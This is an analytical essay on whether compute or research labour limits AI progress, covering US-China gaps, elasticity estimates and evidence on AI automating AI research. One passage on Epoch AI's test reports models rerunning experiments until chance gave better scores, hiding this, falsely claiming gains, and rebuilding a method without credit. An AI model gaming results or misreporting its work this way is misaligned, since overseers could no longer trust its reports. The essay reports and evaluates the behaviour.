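Distillation is harder to assess because companies have good reasons to hide it. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts say this isn't the only explanation for China's progress. R1's central result is difficult to explain by distillation, since the model learned from its own attempts and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. In the *Nature* article, DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models but accepted that V3's web data contained some text generated by them. Distillation could easily explain more of the progress of later models, which had much better models to learn from.

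Chinese developers also have more chips than official sales suggest. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Chinese customs records show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the difference consists of servers that passed through other countries. Many were ordinary servers, but those from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000–450,000 each, which suggests they were AI hardware. Stewart (2026) reports a more cautious estimate in *The Epoch Brief* of $3 billion of smuggled chips for Malaysia alone.

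Even the larger figure doesn't close the gap. Adding 1.5 gigawatts to China's share would reduce the American advantage from about seven times to about five. This assumes that the 72% and 10% shares apply to the world's 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 and exclude all smuggled chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, still forecasts a six- or sevenfold gap in 2027 unless the United States enforces its controls strictly.

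None of the four explanations is enough alone. More compute also contributed. Maier reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and that Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro substantially more reinforcement-learning compute. Still, a lag of a few months at a sevenfold disadvantage is hard to reconcile with the strict view that capability follows the number of chips.

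### Why following costs less than leading

A follower can wait for software progress to make up for its missing compute. If that progress cuts the compute requirement by a factor of s each year, a developer with 1/R of the leader's training compute can match the leader after log R / log s years. These are the waiting times in months:

| Leader's advantage in training compute | If the requirement falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 16-fold a year |
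|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 times | 21 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 times | 27 | 13 | 11 |

A sevenfold disadvantage should therefore mean a lag of 8 to 21 months, which is longer than most measured lags. But the sevenfold gap is between countries, and the gap between the largest training runs may be much smaller. MiniMax used more than twice as large a share of its research compute for final training runs as OpenAI did. A Chinese company that divided its compute like MiniMax could turn a sevenfold disadvantage in research compute into a threefold one in training compute, which would mean a lag of 5 to 12 months.

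MiniMax can probably do this because a follower needs fewer experiments. It can often see which kinds of model succeeded and concentrate on those, without testing all the ideas that failed for the leader. It can also learn from the finished models. In a DeepSeek experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was trained on R1's answers instead. DeepSeek concluded that distillation takes little compute and works well, but that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

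Followers therefore benefit from the leader's compute as well as their own. If American companies had spent half as much on experiments, they would probably have made fewer discoveries, and Chinese companies would have had less to copy. The lag could have stayed at three months while both groups advanced more slowly. A small gap is good evidence that know-how spreads quickly, but weak evidence of how much compute it takes to produce new know-how. Interconnects AI describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

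### A stricter test

The new controls could show how much Chinese developers depended on American chips. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would widen the compute gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By the formula above, doubling the gap adds 3 to 8 months to the lag, depending on the rate of software progress. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) similarly warns of a lag of up to nine months. If the lag stays near three months instead, skill will have made up for far more of the missing compute than the formula implies.

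If the American lead over China grows, the cause will be hard to identify, because the US government and American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). China's own chip production could complicate the comparison further. Even with strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects a compute gap of 5 to 17 times in 2030, depending on how fast Chinese factories expand. The clearest evidence that skill can replace chips at the frontier would be a Chinese laboratory reaching an important new capability first with much less compute than its American rivals.

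## Whether more research labour can replace experiments

Chinese developers could make up for some of their missing chips by copying what American experiments had already shown, but a laboratory at the frontier has nobody to copy. If AI gave it a hundred times as much research labour while its experiment compute stayed the same, it would have to learn more from each experiment or find improvements that need very few experiments. The main technical dispute about a software intelligence explosion is whether it could do so.

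People who expect a compute bottleneck point out that researchers can't tell by thinking alone which ideas will work, so they have to test them, and tests take chips. Extra researchers would design better tests, but once every test was about as good as it could be, more thinking would add little. Progress would then slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Their opponents think laboratories are nowhere near the point where tests can't be improved much.

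### How the elasticity sets a ceiling

The disagreement is largely about σ, the elasticity of substitution in Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort:

F(K, L) = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose experiment compute, K, and research labour, L, both start at 1, compute's weight γ is one half, and labour rises tenfold. If σ is 0.71, ρ is −0.4. L^ρ is then 10^(−0.4), or 0.40, while K^ρ stays at 1, so their average is 0.70. Raising 0.70 to the power −2.5 gives 2.4, so ten times the labour produces 2.4 times the research effort. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ falls towards zero, and research effort approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times its starting level.

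| σ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 300 | no ceiling |

The 0.71 comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI's researchers used it to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before software had become ten times as efficient. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson responds that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling anywhere between 2 and 100.

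The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights given to labour and compute, which Davidson sets equal and treats as a minor detail. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, labour's weight equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, and the share appears to be lower in Anthropic's recent accounts. If labour's weight is one third rather than one half, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to about 8 at σ = 0.83. Compute could therefore be a serious bottleneck even if σ is fairly close to 1.

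### Two estimates from the same data

Companies' purchases give some information about σ. When wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the cheapest mix of labour and compute should raise its compute per employee by σ%. Whitfill and Wu applied this rule to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute per employee rose by a much larger percentage than the ratio of wages to compute prices, so they estimated σ at 2.58.

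Their second version allows for the possibility that larger models may need larger experiments. Instead of compute, it uses the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its frontier models. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

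The results differ because a calculation became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls by 90% relative to wages, while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment of that size then costs ten times as much as before, relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout the period. If compute was getting cheaper, they were choosing to use it in place of people, which makes the two look like substitutes. But if experiments were getting more expensive, companies apparently spent a larger share on them because they couldn't do without them, and compute and people look like complements.

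Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used another method, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89.

### How much of OpenAI's compute went to experiments

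A bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They therefore divided estimates of training compute by three for every company in every year.

Epoch AI has since looked at the same reports more closely. For 2024, OpenAI recorded $3 billion for what it called training compute and $1 billion for research compute, a cost its accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumes two years, which makes the 2024 research bill about $2 billion and the total about $5 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI separates the two categories, but the training category must include much more than final runs, which cost only about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion was about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending that year, which includes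 the cost of serving customers. The $5 billion total is based on investor documents from September 2024, so the part covering the last quarter of the year is a projection.

On these figures, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on experiments and other development for every dollar on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu's method assumes 33 cents. The ratio also changes from year to year, which matters because an error that stayed the same would only change the constant in their equation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* reports that OpenAI expected to spend $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, up from about $5 billion the year before, although its 2025 flagship model took less compute to train than its predecessor.

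If experiments took a growing share of compute between 2014 and 2024, research compute per employee rose faster than Whitfill and Wu's data show, and the first estimate of σ is probably too low. The assumed ratio is a bigger problem for the second estimate, which counts frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. The ratio fixes that number at one third for every company, so the regression can't show whether such experiments were becoming scarce. In effect, it tests whether companies with a given amount of training compute hired fewer people when people became relatively expensive. They didn't, but a company racing its rivals might hire at any price, so this is poor evidence that labour can't replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive in their 2026 paper with Cunningham.

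### What laboratory researchers expect

With so little data, the views of people who run the experiments are useful. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee, giving 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

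| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of 3 to 5 years of AI progress | Speed-up of 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | no estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | no estimate | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

None of the five researchers expected anything close to 900. Most said the main obstacle was the time that experiments take to run, and one said that jobs were already queuing for chips. They disagreed about how much compute is wasted. One thought that eliminating all bugs would make experiments 5% faster, while two others thought it would make them two to five times faster. One wanted bugs to include experiments that run correctly but test the wrong thing. One researcher estimated that running experiments at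 a smaller scale wherever possible would bring a 5% gain, while another estimated a tenfold gain.

With equal weights, a threefold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a σ of about 0.6, and a twentyfold speed-up implies 0.93, both below 1. But the same answers also fit a σ of exactly 1 if labour's weight is 16% in the first case and 44% in the second, so we can't tell from the interviews whether σ or labour's weight is low. The researchers were also estimating AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from adding chips, so the speed-up in software alone would be larger. Forethought found the five researchers through personal contacts and thinks they best represent those who expect fairly fast progress, which makes their caution about compute more striking.

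### Davidson's objections and the replies

Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in the rest of the economy, most likely between 0.83 and 1. The usual estimates are open to doubt, partly because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research would change it by a factor of thousands. The history of AI doesn't supply the missing evidence, because compute has varied far more than labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

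Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggests that a factory with a sudden surplus of workers can't do much with them at first, but people eventually invent methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. He adds that in principle labour can replace compute entirely, since an enormous number of AIs could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This is true but of little practical use, because the AIs themselves run on chips, which can do the arithmetic far more efficiently directly.

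A more important objection is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute used to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Experiments then grow along with labour, so it is no longer true that one input stays fixed.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training run matter. Better software makes these experiments and the largest run more effective by the same factor, so a laboratory still can't run any more of them. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as such experiments have become rarer. This is a good point but not decisive, because if scale-dependent innovations produced most of the measured progress, larger training runs could have kept the rate steady even while researchers were finding fewer new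 ideas.

Economists' estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them better. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed what would happen if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was that AI would progress six times as fast. With σ at 0.71 and equal weights, no number of extra researchers of today's quality could speed up progress that much. The survey answers are guesses about something nobody has tried, but they suggest that better researchers might speed up progress even when adding more researchers wouldn't.

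Supporters of fast automated research also consider the opposite case, a laboratory with today's chips whose staff think 50 times more slowly than real researchers. A bug that now takes an afternoon to find would take them about five weeks, and their chips would often stand idle while they decided what to run next. The laboratory would surely fall far behind. Supporters conclude that it would be an odd coincidence if thinking faster than today's researchers brought no benefit.

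However, labour and chips might be roughly balanced because laboratories choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and stop adding either when it is no longer worth the price. Starting from that balance, losing labour hurts more than adding labour helps. In the formula, with σ at 0.71 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort to a quarter, while ten times the labour multiplies it by only 2.4. The thought experiment shows that research labour is valuable at today's level, which few people deny.

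Davidson relies most on two other arguments. The first is that a low ceiling on the speed-up is implausible in itself. If trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today on existing chips, he can't believe that software would improve less than ten times as fast as it does now, and he doubts that it would be less than 30 times. They could improve every part of the system, design far better tests, and stop hopeless runs early. The second is that the formula assumes the scarcest input holds back all research, whereas a laboratory with several routes to better AI needs only one that takes little compute. One of the interviewed researchers thought fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a special purpose, was such a route, because it uses little compute and is limited mainly by a shortage of people.

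The first of these is an intuition about minds no one has observed, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The second is stronger, but methods that need little compute may bring only limited progress, as the small differences between good scaffolds suggest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists similar ways to work around a shortage of compute, but also warns that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.

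Davidson says that a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This overstates the similarity, since the results in the table already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 900-fold. He cautiously concludes that there is a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### A direct test of research taste

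In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured skill at choosing experiments by how much experiment compute a good researcher saves. They wrote eight AI research problems and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them in training. In an example they published but didn't use, the task is to choose the best 500 million tokens for training a small model from 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

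The person or model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. A model counted as twice as efficient as an expert if it reached the same score in 20 chip-hours instead of 40. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

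Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency at reaching a good result has doubled every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Because everyone used the same coding agent, the difference should come from how they chose and interpreted experiments, not from programming skill. Hiding the code from the models might have handicapped them, but Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it handled the whole job itself.

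Eight problems are too few to measure the advantage precisely. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and a model's efficiency often differed by orders of magnitude between problems, so eight other problems could easily have given a different figure. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score.

TasteVal is relevant to the ceiling, though it doesn't measure σ. In the formula, a researcher who gets 2.3 times as much from each experiment is equivalent to one with 2.3 times as much experiment compute. With equal weights and σ at 0.71, this would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 13. Better taste can therefore ease a compute bottleneck even when more labour of the same quality can't.

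One part of the study comes close to testing whether more thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results in advance and to set conditions for stopping a run early. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, at a total cost 53% higher. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain in efficiency.

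A researcher who could predict results perfectly would hardly need experiments. In a separate test, models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between simply repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. If the slow trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by late 2030.

It is less clear that these skills carry over to a frontier laboratory. Each problem came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that they would be scored but not how, and efficiency fell by roughly half. Unlike the strongest human researchers, the models also rarely reran an experiment to check that an improvement was more than luck. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but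 neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the problems may not have required one.

One chip for 40 hours is also very little computing power by the standards of a frontier laboratory, so the study can't show whether models would recognise an idea that helps only in large training runs. It didn't test how well models choose problems, which is harder to score because even experts disagree about which to choose. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that other researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time.

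### What a decisive experiment would need

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and see which make more progress. This would be expensive with human staff but cheaper with AI researchers. A laboratory could also ask its managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

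The survey would help to establish the weights but would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort 1.38 times if σ is 0.71, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.47 times if it is 2.58, and no manager could tell these increases apart. With a hundred times the labour, the three figures are about 4, 10 and 35. Only a laboratory with a great many capable AI researchers could test an increase that large, and it would have to keep their experiment compute fixed during the test.

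## What has happened as AI takes over research work

Since 2025 AI has taken over much of the daily work of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, which amounts to a large and sudden increase in research labour. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether AI progress depends on labour as well as compute. Both companies were also adding staff and chips, however, so their records can't isolate the effect of labour.

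### Anthropic's internal data

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

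Staff gave a lower figure for their own output. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

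The company also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times their combined hours.

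The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, a familiar weakness of ideas tested only at small scale.

OpenAI's researchers have made a similar change. Until June 2026, agents in the research department ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's data. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

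### How much faster people really work

A literal fourfold productivity gain from AI would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

A survey by METR (2026) suggests one reason for doubt. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have thought worth doing without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic probably would not have assigned someone to it for that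 long.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the gain is fairly large. Kwa (2026) finds that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output under every standard economic model considered, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. For example, if code and all other work count equally and combine as they would at σ = 1, eight times the code with nothing else changed gives the square root of 8, or 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and the one about quality is generous, since many Anthropic staff still thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025.

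Controlled trials would give better evidence than surveys, but they have become hard to run. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next trial's result was unreliable because many developers refused to take part, since they might have to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated the gain.

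METR has since compared two models instead, in the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used one task with a clear score, and it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

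### METR's assessment of Anthropic

People can work much faster without the models improving any faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether the models were improving faster. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

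The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

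METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

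Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public document in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In an unpublished version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the company had already passed that level, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The size of the acceleration surprised some specialists. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

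The best alternative explanation, which the blogger nostalgebraist gives in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have made the same improvement in training as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. This would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers.

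The shape of the curve is uncertain too. The commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. The unreleased models in METR's data make it hard to argue that there was only a jump. So some acceleration is likely, but the public data can't establish that AI caused it, and METR's case that it did rests on evidence METR couldn't publish.

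### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI did double the pace, it must have increased research labour by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses three steps to estimate the increase. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra starts by assuming that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software progress had to account for all of the acceleration. If training compute had been growing 4-fold a year and software efficiency 3-fold, effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year. Doubling that pace means growth of 12 × 12, or 144-fold, a year. Compute still supplies a factor of 4, so software efficiency has to grow 36-fold a year, which is 3.3 times its old pace. If software efficiency had been growing 10-fold a year, 2.6 times its old pace would be enough. Cotra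 puts the software speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

The next assumption is that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better software, and combine with σ = 1. If experiment compute also stays on its previous path, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

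Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. A laboratory that doubles its pace of software progress for six months makes a year's worth of discoveries, so it has to work on problems it would otherwise have reached six months later. If research effort previously had to triple each year to keep progress steady, the laboratory now needs 1.7 times as much effort as it would have needed at the old pace, which requires 3 times as much labour. The fourfold increase from the previous step therefore becomes twelvefold.

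Cotra settles on about ten, but warns that the real figure could easily be much higher or lower. In the same illustration, software progress at three times the old pace would need 81 times the labour after six months, so ten is towards the low end of what these assumptions allow. Ten is close to informal estimates by Anthropic staff, who say the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But these estimates are self-reports and have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

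A tenfold increase in this sense is a larger gain than replacing one researcher with ten, because ten people have to coordinate and often duplicate each other's work. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

### What the gap implies about compute

If ten times the labour only doubles progress, each doubling of labour adds about 23% to progress. The gain is this small mainly because training compute and experiment compute haven't sped up as well. This is only limited evidence that compute still matters a great deal, because much of the result comes from Cotra's choice to give labour and experiment compute equal weight. If labour had a weight of one third, the middle step would require 8 to 27 times the labour instead of 4 to 9 times.

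An independent measurement of the labour increase would make the argument much less circular. Suppose software progress really became 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and ideas did not get harder to find. If AI had raised labour 12-fold, labour's weight would be only 37–44%, less than that of experiment compute. If AI had raised labour 4-fold, labour's weight would be 66–79%. If AI had only doubled labour, labour alone couldn't explain the acceleration, and better training methods or something else must have contributed. People who doubt that researchers have become much more productive therefore have reason to doubt METR's 80%.

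Compute has evidently not stopped the acceleration so far. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from speeding up further over the next year, although Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Anthropic does describe people as one bottleneck. Claude now produces code faster than staff can review it, so the company has added an automated reviewer. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

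Amdahl's law is another reason to be cautious about the tenfold figure, which would require AI to take over at least 90% of a researcher's old job. Choosing experiments, instructing agents, checking their work and talking to colleagues would all have to fit into the remaining tenth, unless AI sped those up too. Agents don't seem that capable yet. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November data, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running models. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's agents could handle real tasks of only about 12 minutes at 80% reliability. A person therefore still has to check most of the longer work.

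### Tests of independent research

The evidence from inside the companies mostly concerns people and AI working together. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a useful training method by themselves. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to find a new method that improved on a strong existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the models' results with SDPO, a method people recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

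GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting methods it already had access to. By a more generous count it achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although it claimed otherwise. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the records show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

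Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still didn't match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. These models struggled to carry out a good idea they already knew, so difficulty in coming up with ideas can't be the whole explanation.

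SDPO is a single successful invention, and most human researchers given the same task would probably also fail to match it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a broader standard in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would grade a conference submission.

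The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help only with logistics and one bug in their scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

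The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' starting ideas, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Neither spent half of its budget for model use, although both had identified their papers as inadequate. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better experiment.

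Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Cheating may have been less tempting because there was no numerical score to inflate. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the same questions. Two papers are a very small sample, but GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

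These failures are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. An agent that needs a person to choose its direction and catch its mistakes can still save that person a lot of work. Anthropic's staff also use unreleased models that are better than the ones in these tests. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score, which agents do well. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

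### What people still supply

People still contribute mainly research taste and judgement. They choose the problem, decide what evidence would answer it, notice when an approach has failed and check whether a reported success is real. OpenAI counts its system as a "research intern", meaning that it can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

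Models are quickly improving at some of this judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

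Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, again with Claude as the judge. In TasteVal, the efficiency with which models choose experiments has doubled every three months. All these measures cover decisions that researchers can assess within hours or days. Skill at choosing a research programme is harder to measure because it can take months to tell whether the choice was good, and nobody has published a comparable trend for it.

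## How fast each view expects capabilities to grow

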